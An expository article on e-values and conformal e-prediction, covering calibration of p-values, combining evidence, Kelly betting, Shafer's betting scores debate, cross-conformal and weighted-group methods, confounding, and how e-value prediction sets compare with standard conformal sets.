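The bound is exact for a ticket that pays 1/α with probability α and nothing otherwise. An ordinary significance test at level α is such a bet, because it stakes everything on the data falling in a rejection region of probability α. More general e-variables can also pay something when the evidence is weaker.

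### Exchanging p-values and e-values

Shafer explains why treating a p-value of 0.01 as a hundredfold gain would be cheating. A bettor could have multiplied the stake by 100 with an all-or-nothing bet at level 0.01, but only by knowing in advance that the p-value would come out at 0.01. Also, $1/p$ cannot be the payoff of a fair bet, because its expected value is infinite if $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

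A p-value therefore has to shrink on its way to becoming an e-value. A decreasing function $f$ that turns every p-value into an e-value is called a calibrator. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that $f$ is a calibrator exactly when the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. The simplest family is

$$f(p) = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

With $\kappa = 1/2$, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.01^{-1/2} = 5$. Shafer prefers $p^{-1/2} - 1$ because it is easy to remember and calculate. It gives 9 for the same p-value.

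In the other direction, $\min(1, 1/e)$ is a conservative p-value by the error bound above, and no valid rule for converting e-values gives a smaller one. If a ticket pays 5 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing, a rule that turned an e-value of 5 into a p-value below 0.2 would give that p-value a fifth of the time, which is more often than a valid p-value allows.

| Original p-value | E-value with κ = 1/2 | Converted back to a p-value | Shafer's rule |
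|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 9.0 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 0.063 | 30.6 |

Converting the p-value 0.01 to an e-value and back gives 0.20. Part of this loss of evidence is unavoidable. Since the calibrator $f$ is decreasing, the area under it up to $p$ is at least $p f(p)$. The whole area is at most 1, so $f(p)$ can't exceed $1/p$. It reaches $1/p$ only if $f$ is constant up to $p$ and zero above it. A calibrator designed for a range of p-values must give smaller e-values at each of them. Converting back loses more evidence because Markov's inequality has to hold even for e-variables that take only one nonzero value, which makes it loose for others.

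Vovk and Wang warn that choosing κ after seeing the p-value, to make the result as large as possible, does not give a valid e-value. At $p = 0.01$ this maximum is 8. Averaging over all κ does give a valid e-value, which is about 4.5 at the same $p$.

Betting directly is often better than converting a p-value. Eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin have probability 0.055. The calibrator with κ = 1/2 turns this p-value into an e-value of 2.1, while the bet on the biased coin gives 6.4.

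### Combining evidence

The average of several e-values is an e-value, even when they depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. In betting terms, averaging means dividing the stake equally among the tickets. For example, three analyses of the same dataset with e-values 12, 3 and 0 combine to give 5. Suppose another rule also produces an e-value under any dependence and treats all the e-values alike. Vovk and Wang prove that whenever this rule gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large.

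Multiplication can give much stronger evidence, but each factor must be fair given the earlier ones. For two factors, this means $\mathbb{E}[E_2 \mid E_1] \le 1$, and then

$$\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2] = \mathbb{E}\big[E_1\,\mathbb{E}[E_2 \mid E_1]\big] \le \mathbb{E}[E_1] \le 1.$$

The condition rules out counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a ticket pays 2 for heads and nothing for tails, and two laboratories report its payoff for the same toss of a fair coin. The product of the two reported payoffs is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 2.

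Independent e-values satisfy the condition, but independence is not necessary. A scientist may look at the first result before deciding whether to run a second experiment and how to design it. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, cited in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Checking in this way invalidates an ordinary p-value, but not the product of the e-values, which corresponds to a gambler reinvesting the winnings.

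Shafer compares averaging e-values with multiplying them, using the example of a scientist searching for a significant factor. The scientist tests 20 chemicals at the 5% level, and only the last test succeeds. Treated as all-or-nothing bets, the tests give nineteen e-values of 0 and one of 20, and their average of 1 is no evidence. If the scientist had made more cautious bets and each had returned 1.2, the product would be about 38.

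P-values are harder to combine. Even their average is not a p-value unless we double it. If $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $U$ and $1 - U$ are both valid p-values, but their average is always 1/2. A p-value may be 1/2 or less at most half the time, so we have to multiply the average by at least 2.

E-values give a short proof that doubling the average p-value $\bar p$ is also sufficient. For a fixed level ε, let $g(p) = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}(1 - p/\varepsilon)$ for $p$ below ε and 0 above it. The area under $g$ is 1, so $g$ is a calibrator, and the average of the numbers $g(p_i)$ is an e-value. Because $g$ is convex, this e-value is at least $g(\bar p)$. If $2\bar p \le \varepsilon$, then $g(\bar p) \ge 1/\varepsilon$, so the e-value is also at least $1/\varepsilon$, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most ε. Ruodu Wang remarks in the published discussion of Shafer's paper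 that every method of merging p-values that cannot be improved must use e-values in this way.

### Kelly's rule

So far we have treated the bet as given. If we choose the bet with the largest expected payoff under the alternative $Q$, we risk losing everything even when $Q$ is true. For the biased coin, this means staking everything on heads at every toss. The average gain is 50% per toss, but the first tails ruins us, and the chance of surviving ten tosses is only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

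In 1956, John Kelly proposed maximising the expected logarithm of capital instead. The payoffs of successive bets multiply, so their logarithms add, and the law of large numbers applies to the logarithms. Over many similar bets, the strategy with the largest expected logarithm therefore makes capital grow fastest.

The best bet by this rule is the likelihood ratio $Q/P$. To see this, write any competing bet as $R/P$, where $R$ is its implied alternative. (A bet with an expected value below 1 can be scaled up first.) Since $\log x \le x - 1$,

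$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{Q}{P}\right] - \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{R}{P}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{R}{Q}\right] \ge 1 - \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\frac{R}{Q}\right] \ge 0.$$

The last step holds because $\mathbb{E}_Q[R/Q]$ is a sum of probabilities under $R$, which is at most 1. The difference on the left is the relative entropy of $Q$ with respect to $R$, and it measures how much growth we lose by betting on the wrong alternative. The best achievable growth is the relative entropy of $Q$ with respect to $P$. For our coin it is 0.13 per toss, and 75 heads in 100 tosses multiply the stake by about 480,000.

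Expected log growth is now used for e-values as power is for ordinary tests, as in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026). Shafer recommends reporting it before the experiment as an "implied target", the exponential of the expected log payoff under the alternative $Q$. If the target is close to 1, the study can be expected to yield little evidence against the null hypothesis even if $Q$ is true.

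Kelly's rule needs a specific alternative hypothesis, but often we have only a vague one, such as "the coin favours heads". If we maximise growth in the worst case, we must allow for a coin that favours heads only very slightly. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) shows that for an alternative like this, the worst-case rule chooses a ticket that always pays 1 and so never gains anything. One remedy is to ignore effects too small to matter. Another, due to Peter Grünwald and colleagues, is to compare each bet's growth with that of the best bet for each possible alternative, and choose the bet whose largest shortfall is smallest.

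We can also spread the stake over several alternatives. If we put half on a bias of 0.6 and half on a bias of 0.75, we finish with at least half of what the better bet alone would have earned. Another hedge is to keep some money in cash. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) recommends this when testing many hypotheses in turn, since a log-optimal bet tends to lose money on true hypotheses. Replacing $E$ by $1 - \lambda + \lambda E$ limits the loss on each hypothesis to a fraction λ of the capital.

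### Jeffreys's scale

Harold Jeffreys proposed verbal labels for Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor against a simple hypothesis is an e-value, and Vovk and Wang adopt his labels as a rule of thumb for e-values.

| E-value | Evidence against the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | None; the hypothesis is supported |
| 1 to 3.16 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
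| 3.16 to 10 | Substantial |
| 10 to 31.6 | Strong |
| 31.6 to 100 | Very strong |
| Above 100 | Decisive |

The boundaries of Jeffreys's scale are powers of the square root of 10, chosen by convention, and calling evidence "strong" at 10 does not follow from any theorem. The error bound guarantees only that an e-value of 10 or more has probability at most 10% when the hypothesis is true. Vovk notes that Jeffreys matched a p-value of 5% with 3.16 and a p-value of 1% with 10, close to the 3.5 and 9 that Shafer's rule gives.

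Shafer would not accept the first row as it stands. A bet may lose simply because the bettor chose a poor alternative, and the bettor should then try a different bet next time.

### Betting scores or p-values?

Shafer's main argument for betting scores is that people understand them. People know that a gambler can win by luck, so a report that someone turned \$1 into \$10 by betting against a weather app conveys both the evidence and the remaining doubt. A p-value, by contrast, refers to a family of tests and to results more extreme than the one observed.

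Shafer also gives examples in which p-values mislead. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 10, and its mean is 0 under the hypothesis and 37 under the alternative. If we observe 16.5, the p-value is just under 0.05, and a standard test with 98% power rejects the hypothesis. But 16.5 is closer to 0 than to 37, and the likelihood-ratio bet returns 0.48 times the stake, a loss of more than half. An expert would notice this without any bets, and Shafer agrees that the language of betting does not change the expert's conclusion.

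Several discussants doubted that betting is easier to understand. Christian Hennig argued that statistical inference is inherently difficult, that many people are uncomfortable with gambling, and that Shafer's examples use unrealistically precise alternatives. Others asked for experiments on whether people interpret betting scores more accurately, and Judith ter Schure offered to try to design one. Without such experiments, the claim that betting is easier to understand is only plausible.

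Ryan Martin pointed out that betting scores must be smaller than $1/p$ and asked why statisticians should accept less efficient procedures. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, consider $n$ independent normal observations with standard deviation 1 and test whether their mean is 0. The standard 5% test rejects when the sample average is more than $1.96/\sqrt n$ from zero. An e-value designed for the same task reaches 20 only when the average is about $2.72/\sqrt n$ from zero. At a sample size that gives the standard test 80% power, the e-value test has about 53%, and it would need about 60% more data to reach 80%.

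This loss of power comes from the choice of bet. The all-or-nothing bet behind the standard test is also an e-variable and has the same power as the test, but when it loses, it leaves nothing to bet with in the next experiment. Shafer considers that bet appropriate for a single decision at a fixed sample size. A log-optimal bet gives up some power so that betting can continue. It also allows early stopping, which in preliminary experiments with t-tests by Grünwald and colleagues brought the amount of data needed back to about that of the standard test. E-values also allow the significance level to be chosen after seeing the data. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) proves that tests that stay valid under such a choice essentially have to take the form "reject when $e \ge 1/\alpha$".

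Philip Dawid raised a different objection, that there are far too many possible bets when there is no serious alternative. Shafer proposed averaging them. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objected that Shafer's conversion rule $p^{-1/2} - 1$ has no apparent justification and proposed the negative logarithm of the p-value instead. The negative natural logarithm is a valid calibrator, but Shafer replied that a score of 10 would then require a p-value of about 0.00005, which is far stricter than the usual comparisons between p-values and Bayes factors.

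P-values also depend on a choice, that of the test statistic. Shafer describes how Ronald Fisher analysed 26,306 throws of twelve dice in 1925. A general test for any departure from fairness gave a p-value of 0.00003, while a test that counted only fives and sixes gave a p-value of 1 in 5 million. Shafer's rule converts these to betting scores of roughly 200 and 2,000.

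## How conformal e-predictors work

For each candidate label, a conformal predictor tests whether the data, completed with that label, still look exchangeable. The test can use a bet instead of a p-value, which gives the label an e-value measuring the evidence against it. Vovk calls this conformal e-prediction, and the April 2025 revision of his working paper gives the definitions and proofs.

### Scores that average at most 1

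Given $n$ labelled observations and one new object with a candidate label, a conformal e-predictor assigns a nonconformity score $\alpha_i$ to each of the $n+1$ observations. The scores must be nonnegative and average at most 1, and reordering the observations must not change any observation's score. The e-value of the candidate label is the score of the new observation.

A conformal e-predictor can be pictured as a raffle with $n+1$ tickets at £1 each. The scores are the tickets' prizes, which add up to no more than the money from ticket sales. The new observation is a ticket drawn at random.

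The validity proof is a formal version of this picture. Suppose the candidate label is the true one, and fix the unordered bag of $n+1$ observations. Under exchangeability, each member of the bag is equally likely to be the new observation, so the expected e-value is the plain average of the scores:

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid \text{bag}] = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\alpha_i \le 1.$$

Averaging over all possible bags gives $\mathbb{E}[e] \le 1$. If the scores always average exactly 1, the e-value of the true label has expectation exactly 1. Scores with a lower average give weaker evidence than necessary, because scaling them up to an average of 1 would preserve validity.

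The full output of a conformal e-predictor is an e-value for each possible label. A user can keep the labels whose e-values fall below a threshold to get a prediction set, or take the label with the smallest e-value as a point prediction. Vovk calls the smallest e-value the e-credibility and the next smallest the e-confidence. A good prediction has a large e-confidence and an e-credibility that isn't large. If even the smallest e-value is large, the new observation looks strange whatever its label.

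### Normalised scores

Most nonconformity scores, such as a model's absolute error, do not average 1. Dividing each by the average of all $n+1$ solves this. With calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a score $s_{\text{new}}$ for the candidate label,

$$e = \frac{(n+1)\, s_{\text{new}}}{s_1 + \dots + s_n + s_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose nine calibration scores sum to 9 and the candidate has a score of 11. The ten scores sum to 20, so the e-value is 10 × 11/20 = 5.5. The candidate's score is 11 times the calibration average, but the e-value is half that because it divides by the average of all ten scores, which the candidate raises from 1 to 2. For the same reason, the e-value from $n$ calibration scores cannot exceed $n+1$, however extreme the candidate. The limit here is 10, the reciprocal of the smallest possible conformal p-value, 1/10.

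The parcel depot's nine calibration errors sum to 6.4. For a parcel with an estimated weight of 5.0 kg, they give the following results.

| Candidate weight (kg) | Conformal p-value | E-value from errors | E-value from squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 6.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 7.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 15.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 9.3 |

The p-value is the same for 7.5 kg and 15 kg because it depends only on rank, and both errors are larger than all nine calibration errors. The e-value, however, more than doubles. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this construction the soft-rank e-variable and notes that it compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

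This sensitivity makes the choice of score harder. Squaring every error leaves the p-values unchanged but changes all the e-values. Normalising does not narrow the choice, because dividing scores by their average changes nothing if they already average 1. Every e-predictor whose values average exactly 1, the most that validity allows, is therefore a normalised score. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, say there is little guidance on which score to normalise, and they cite experiments by Etienne Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan in which the results depended heavily on that choice.

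### The support-vector version of 1998

The first conformal e-predictor used support vector machines. Such a machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. Its support vectors are the training examples on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of that edge, and they alone determine the boundary. Gammerman and colleagues gave each support vector a score of 1 and every other example a score of 0. If $|SV|$ is the number of support vectors, normalising gives

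$$e = \begin{cases} (n+1)/|SV| & \text{if the new example is a support vector,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The method trains the machine twice, once with each possible label for the new example. If 5% of the examples are support vectors and the new one is among them, the label used in that training gets an e-value of 20. The paper proves that the new example is a support vector under at least one of the two labels, so there is some evidence against at least one label.

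Gammerman and colleagues tested the method on US postal service images of handwritten 2s and 7s, using 800 for training and 100 for testing. Choosing the label with the smaller e-value produced five errors and one tie. An ordinary support vector machine made one error. The paper attributes the extra errors to digits that were support vectors under both labels. A wrong label typically makes the machine use more support vectors, which lowers that label's e-value.

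The researchers therefore let the ordinary machine choose the label and used the e-value of the rejected label, typically about 10, only to measure confidence. The e-value of the chosen label was useful as a warning. For 93 digits it gave no evidence against the choice, and all 93 choices were right. For six others it was around 11, so both labels looked implausible, and the machine's only error was one of these six.

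Scores of 0 and 1 are crude because they record only whether an example is a support vector. The 1998 paper proposed replacing them with an increasing function of each example's weight in the machine's solution, divided by the average of that function over the examples. This proposal already contains the general normalised form, although Koning and van Meer trace that form to Vovk's 2020 working paper.

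### Split and cross-conformal versions

As with p-values, a split version avoids retraining for every candidate label. It normalises the scores of the calibration part together with the new score, and the same proof works if we treat the training part as fixed. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, one simple score is 1 divided by the probability it gives to the label.

The cross-conformal version makes better use of the data than a single split. It divides the data into $K$ folds, uses each fold in turn for calibration and the other folds for training, and averages the $K$ e-values. Since an average of e-values is an e-value, the result is still valid.

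The p-value version of cross-conformal prediction came first, in Vovk's *Cross-conformal predictors* (2012), and essentially averaged the p-values from the folds. Vovk tested it on a collection of 4,601 emails, measuring a spam filter's confidence as 1 minus the second-largest p-value. Using ten folds instead of a single split reduced the standard deviation of the average confidence across random splits from 0.149 to 0.055 percentage points. The error rates stayed close to their nominal levels.

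However, an average of p-values must be doubled to be a valid p-value, so Angelopoulos and colleagues prove coverage of only about 1−2α for cross-conformal sets built at level α. In practice, these sets generally achieve 1−α. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) presents a closely related method whose guarantee has the same factor of 2. Vovk notes that this factor cannot be removed in general.

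Vovk's 2012 paper also gives a case in which the p-value version fails. Ten examples arrive in random order, the last is the test example, and each fold contains a single example. To compare the test example with any other, the method uses a model trained on the remaining eight. Each pair therefore has its own model, and the comparisons can run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Vovk arranges them so that each example conforms better than four or five of the other nine. The test example's p-value is then always 0.5 or 0.6, and a predictor at level 0.6 errs every time. By placing the same circle among 100 examples, he gets a 10% error rate at the 6% level. Such comparisons may be rare, but the e-value version remains valid even when they occur.

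### Overlapping and weighted groups

Like coverage, the guarantee $\mathbb{E}[e] \le 1$ holds only on average over the whole population. Mondrian conformal prediction, the standard way to calibrate p-values separately for each group, needs groups that do not overlap. With e-values, we can require the scores to average at most 1 within each group even when the groups overlap.

Membership can also be a matter of degree. Let $\kappa(z)$ be a nonnegative weight that says how far observation $z$ belongs to a category, such as a weight that is largest at age 40 and falls off on either side. Vovk requires, for every category on a finite list,

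$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\kappa(z_i) \le \sum_i \kappa(z_i).$$

An ordinary group has weights of 0 and 1, and the condition is then that the average score in the group is at most 1. The condition is enough because, with the bag fixed as before, each observation is equally likely to be the new one. Dividing both sides by $n+1$ therefore turns the left side into the expected value of $e\,\kappa$ for the new observation and the right side into the expected value of $\kappa$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[e\,\kappa] \le \mathbb{E}[\kappa]$, and the expected e-value of the true label among members of an ordinary group is at most 1. The weights may depend on labels as well as objects. In one of Vovk's examples, a test for Covid has to be valid separately for people with and without the disease.

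These conditions are linear in the scores, which makes them easy to work with. Consider a European woman, a non-European woman, a European man and a non-European man. Suppose the scores must average exactly 1 among women, among men and among Europeans. If the European woman has score $a$, the non-European woman and the European man must each have $2-a$, and the non-European man must have $a$. This leaves only $a$ to choose, between 0 and 2. With many observations and few groups, there is far more freedom in choosing the scores.

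Small groups limit the evidence because the scores in a group of $g$ people sum to at most $g$, so no member can have an e-value above $g$. Vovk also does not specify which permitted scores to use, and a poor choice will produce valid e-values that exclude nothing. Researchers have since extended the p-value method to overlapping and weighted groups too, but Vovk considers the e-value version much easier and more natural.

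### Averages over time

Unlike smoothed conformal p-values, conformal e-values at different online steps are not independent. Vovk shows this with a fair coin. Let each toss be its own score, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and normalise. If the first $n$ tosses include $k$ heads, with $k \ge 1$, the next e-value is $(n+1)/(k+1)$ for heads and 0 for tails. Its expected value given the past is therefore

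$$\frac{n+1}{2(k+1)}.$$

The expected e-value for the next toss is 1.25 after three heads in nine tosses and 0.625 after seven. The bet is fair on average over all possible pasts but not after each particular past, so one cannot simply treat the running product of successive e-values as a capital process.

The bets are fair if we look at time in reverse. Suppose we know the bag of the first $n$ observations and everything that came later. Each member of the bag is equally likely to have come $n$th, so the $n$th e-value $e_n$ has an expectation of at most 1 given all the later ones. If no e-value can exceed a constant $C$, a standard bound for sums of this kind, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

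$$P\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e_n \ge 1+\varepsilon\right) \le e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N/C^2}.$$

With $C = 10$, the chance that the average over 100,000 IID observations reaches 1.1 is at most $e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a billion. In the long run, the average of the true labels' e-values almost surely does not stay above 1 by any fixed amount. If the scores always average exactly 1, it converges to 1. A similar result holds within each of several overlapping groups if the scores average exactly 1 in each.

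The bound $C$ is a real restriction, because normalised e-values can be as large as the number of observations. Vovk shows what can go wrong without it. Let the observations be IID draws from a continuous distribution, and at step $n$ give the largest observation so far a score of $n$ and all the others 0. The newest observation is the largest with probability $1/n$, so

$$e_n = \begin{cases} n & \text{with probability } 1/n, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

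Every $e_n$ has an expected value of exactly 1, and in this example they are even independent. For large $k$, the number of new records in the block of steps from $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}-1$ approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Blocks with 20 records are extremely rare, but they keep occurring because there are infinitely many blocks. Each record in such a block adds at least $2^k$ to the total, and there have been fewer than $2^{k+1}$ observations by the end of the block, so 20 records push the average above 10. The same argument works for any number of records, so the limit superior of the average is infinite.

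Capping the e-values avoids this. If we replace every e-value above $N^{1/3}$ with $N^{1/3}$, the probability bound becomes $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N^{1/3}}$. For a million observations, the cap is 100, which is the threshold for decisive evidence on Jeffreys's scale, and the chance that the capped e-values average 1.2 or more is at most 0.03%. This result is still weaker than independent errors, and Vovk concedes that the picture for p-values is simpler and nicer.

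### The best score under the log criterion

An e-predictor that gives every label an e-value of 1 is valid but useless, because we want false labels to have large e-values. Vovk measures how large they are by summing the logarithms of the false labels' e-values for each test object and averaging the sums over the test set.

He finds the best score for an idealised case in which the training set is infinite, so that the probabilities of the labels are known. Suppose first that there are no objects and label $y$ has probability $P(y)$. Every e-variable that wastes no evidence is a likelihood ratio $Q/P$ for some distribution $Q$. Label $y$ is false whenever the true label is a different one, which happens with probability $1-P(y)$. We therefore have to choose $Q$ to maximise

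$$\sum_y \big(1-P(y)\big)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

By the argument behind Kelly's rule, the best $Q$ is proportional to the weights $1-P(y)$. If there are $m$ labels, these weights sum to $m-1$, so the best e-value is

$$e(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\cdot\frac{1-P(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The second factor is the odds against the label. When each label comes with an object, the same formula holds for the label's conditional probability given the object. Staking more on some objects than on others cannot improve the criterion, by Jensen's inequality.

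If we add up the logarithms of the e-values for all labels, true and false, the best e-value becomes $1/(m P(y))$. The two rules differ most when there are few labels.

| Probability of the label | E-value from the odds | E-value from the inverse probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels: 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Two labels: 0.1 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Three labels: 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Three labels: 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
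| Three labels: 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

This distinction does not arise for p-values, because the odds and the inverse probability rank labels in the same order. For ordinary prediction sets, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reports that several lines of work identify the inverse conditional density as the best score in large samples.

In practice we have to estimate the probabilities with a model and normalise the resulting scores. Poor estimates weaken the evidence against false labels, but the e-values remain valid.

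Koning and van Meer question the log criterion. Logarithms suit a gambler who reinvests the winnings over many rounds, while a conformal prediction is often a single bet. They compared criteria on an image of a handwritten "d", with 62 possible characters. The log-optimal e-values gave very strong evidence against unlikely characters such as "9" and "R", but at least 13 characters had e-values of about 10 or less. Under a second criterion, increases count for less as the e-value grows, but this happens more slowly than with the logarithm, and increases beyond 1,000 count for nothing. This criterion gave every character except "d" an e-value of at least 100. The example is a single illustrative image, but it shows why the choice of criterion should depend on the purpose. A doctor who wants to rule out many unlikely diseases might prefer the logarithm, while someone who needs a single answer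 might not.

### Experiments on splitting and averaging

The theory does not determine how much data to use for training and how much for calibration. Vovk (2026) studied this by simulation in *Aggregation in conformal e-classification*. Each observation was a label from 2, 10 or 100 classes, with no object. In each of 10,000 runs, he drew the class probabilities from Jeffreys's prior, a standard distribution for unknown probabilities, and generated 12,000 training labels. The predictor estimated the probabilities from the class counts and used the odds against each label as its score. Vovk measured quality by the average logarithm of the false labels' e-values.

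No single proportion worked everywhere. With 100 classes there are many probabilities to learn, and most of the data should go to training. With two classes there is only one, and nearly all the data should go to calibration. The best number of folds varied accordingly:

| Classes | Best cross-conformal design | Training labels per model | Calibration labels per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 folds | 10,800 | 1,200 |
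| 10 | 3 folds | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 20 folds, training on one and calibrating on 19 | 600 | 11,400 |

With the p-value version, by contrast, adding folds never hurt performance, and using one observation per fold gave exactly the same p-values as full conformal prediction. Because data without objects contain many ties, those p-values performed well only with random tie-breaking, which e-values do not need.

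Folds restrict the possible proportions, so Vovk also tried repeatedly splitting the data at random in a chosen proportion and averaging the e-values. This did about as well as cross-conformal prediction, or slightly worse for the same number of e-values averaged. He recommends random splitting when a sensible proportion is known, because it allows any proportion and any number of repetitions. When nothing is known about the proportion, he recommends drawing it at random for each split. That worked with two classes but reduced quality somewhat with 10 or 100.

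Averaging more e-values always improved the measured quality, but partly because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which raises the score even if the evidence is no better in practice. Vovk leaves open whether the improvement is real. He is more confident that averaging makes the results stable. For one dataset with 10 classes, he made 1,000 random splits and computed the e-value of the rarest label, which had a probability of about 0.00008. The e-values fell into two clusters, one below 800 and one above. This is probably because such a label appears only about once in 12,000 observations, so the e-value depends heavily on whether that one observation lands in the training part or the calibration part. A single split gives an e-value from one of the clusters by chance, while the average over many splits hardly varies.

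In full conformal e-prediction with 10 and 100 classes, the e-values were much better when Vovk computed each observation's score from class counts that excluded that observation. He has no theoretical explanation for this. It is also unclear how far any of these results apply to classifiers with real inputs, such as images, where learning is harder than counting labels.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

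Exchangeability fails when we want to predict what would happen if we intervened. Suppose doctors mostly give a drug to patients with mild illness. Treated patients then do well partly because they were less ill before treatment, so their outcomes poorly predict what would happen if everyone received the drug. Severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding*, construct valid e-values for this problem when the confounder is observed and all variables take finitely many values. Let $x$ be the treatment, $y$ an outcome and $z$ a level of the confounder. With $N$ past patients, they estimate the probability of $y$ under the intervention by

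$$F_y = \sum_z \frac{\#\{z\}+1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{\#\{x,y,z\}+1}{\#\{x,z\}+1},$$

where # counts the patients with the given values. The first factor estimates how common each level of severity is among all patients, and the second estimates how often $y$ follows the treatment at that level. If $p_y$ is the true probability of $y$ under the intervention, then $\mathbb{E}[p_y/F_y] \le 1$. The proof applies conformal e-prediction to each of the two factors and multiplies the results. It follows that, for any distribution $Q$ over outcomes chosen in advance, $Q(y)/F_y$ is an e-value for the outcome of the next patient who receives the treatment by decree.

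Suppose we want to exclude death, so $Q$ puts all its weight there. Of 99 past patients, 49 had mild illness and 50 severe. Doctors treated 39 of the mild cases and 9 of the severe ones, and no treated patient died. Then

$$F_{\text{death}} = \frac{50}{100}\cdot\frac{1}{40} + \frac{51}{100}\cdot\frac{1}{10} = 0.0635,$$

and the e-value against death is about 16. If we ignored severity and simply looked at the 48 treated patients, the e-value would be 49. That would overstate the evidence, because only nine of them were severely ill.

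The estimate becomes more conservative as the number of confounder levels grows, because each level adds its own +1. The result holds if doctors choose treatments based on earlier treatments and earlier patients' severity, but the proof does not cover doctors who also learn from earlier outcomes. Vovk and Wang suggest trying conformal test martingales for that case.

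## Prediction sets made from e-values, compared with standard conformal sets

The simplest way to get a set of labels with a stated coverage from a conformal e-predictor is to fix an error level ε and keep every label whose e-value is below 1/ε. Balinsky and Balinsky (2024), in *Enhancing Conformal Prediction Using E-Test Statistics*, proposed this set for the normalised score, which is the new observation's score divided by the average of all $n+1$ scores. The set misses the true label only when that label's e-value is at least 1/ε. By Markov's inequality, this has probability at most ε, so coverage is at least 1−ε.

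With normalised scores, the rule amounts to a cut-off. If the calibration scores sum to $S$, the set keeps a label when its score satisfies

$$s_{\text{new}} < \frac{S}{\varepsilon(n+1) - 1},$$

provided that $\varepsilon(n+1)$ is greater than 1. Otherwise no e-value can reach 1/ε, and the set contains every label.

### The standard set always fits inside

Vovk proves that the standard conformal set, built from the same scores at the same level, never contains a label that the e-value set leaves out. Let the scores $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n+1}$ average at most 1, so that the candidate's e-value $e$ is $\alpha_{n+1}$, and let $p$ be its conformal p-value. By definition, $(n+1)p$ of the scores are at least as large as $\alpha_{n+1}$. No score is negative, so

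$$(n+1)\,p\,\alpha_{n+1} \le \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \alpha_i \le n+1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e \le \frac{1}{p}.$$

If the e-value set excludes a label, then $e \ge 1/\varepsilon$. Therefore $p \le \varepsilon$, so the standard set excludes the label too.

Both sets have the same coverage guarantee, so switching to the e-value set can only add labels for no benefit. Decision theorists call a set predictor inadmissible if another one with the same guarantee is never larger and sometimes smaller. Vovk shows that when all the scores differ, the e-value set is admissible only if each score is very close to either 0 or 1/ε. The bet is then almost all-or-nothing, and the e-value set is nearly the same as the standard set.

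### How much larger the sets are

The parcel depot's nine calibration errors sum to 6.4 kg. For a parcel with an estimated weight of 5.0 kg, the standard interval at ε = 0.1 is 3.0 to 7.0 kg, while the e-value set excludes nothing because $\varepsilon(n+1)$ equals 1. At ε = 0.2, the standard interval is 3.8 to 6.2 kg. The e-value cut-off is an error of 6.4 kg, so the e-value set contains every weight below 11.4 kg.

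More calibration data helps, but the e-value set is still wider than the standard one. With 99 scores that average 1 and ε = 0.1, the e-value set excludes only scores of 99/9 = 11 or more. The standard set excludes anything above the tenth-largest calibration score, which is about 2.3 if the scores follow an exponential distribution. For such scores, the true label's e-value reaches 10 with probability 0.9⁹⁹, or about 3 in 100,000. The e-value set is wider because its error rate is far below the 10% the user asked for.

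Alami, Zakharia and Ben Taieb (2026), in *Set-Preserving Calibration from Conformal P-Values to E-Values*, show that the ratio of e-value interval length to standard interval length tends to $\mu/(\varepsilon q)$ as the calibration set grows. Here $\mu$ is the average absolute error and $q$ is the absolute error that the model exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The limit is about 4.3 for exponential errors when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For a linear model of California house prices, the formula gives 4.885, and the measured ratio was 4.884. Across three regression datasets and three models, the e-value intervals were between 4.3 and 5.3 times as long as the standard ones, and they covered at least 99.7% of the test labels when the target was 90%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the e-value sets contained all ten labels for every model, while the standard sets contained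 between five and seven on average.

A different score can make the e-value prediction set smaller. For exponential scores and a large calibration set, cubing every score leaves the standard set unchanged but lowers the e-value cut-off from about 10 to 3.9, which is close to the lowest possible with any power.

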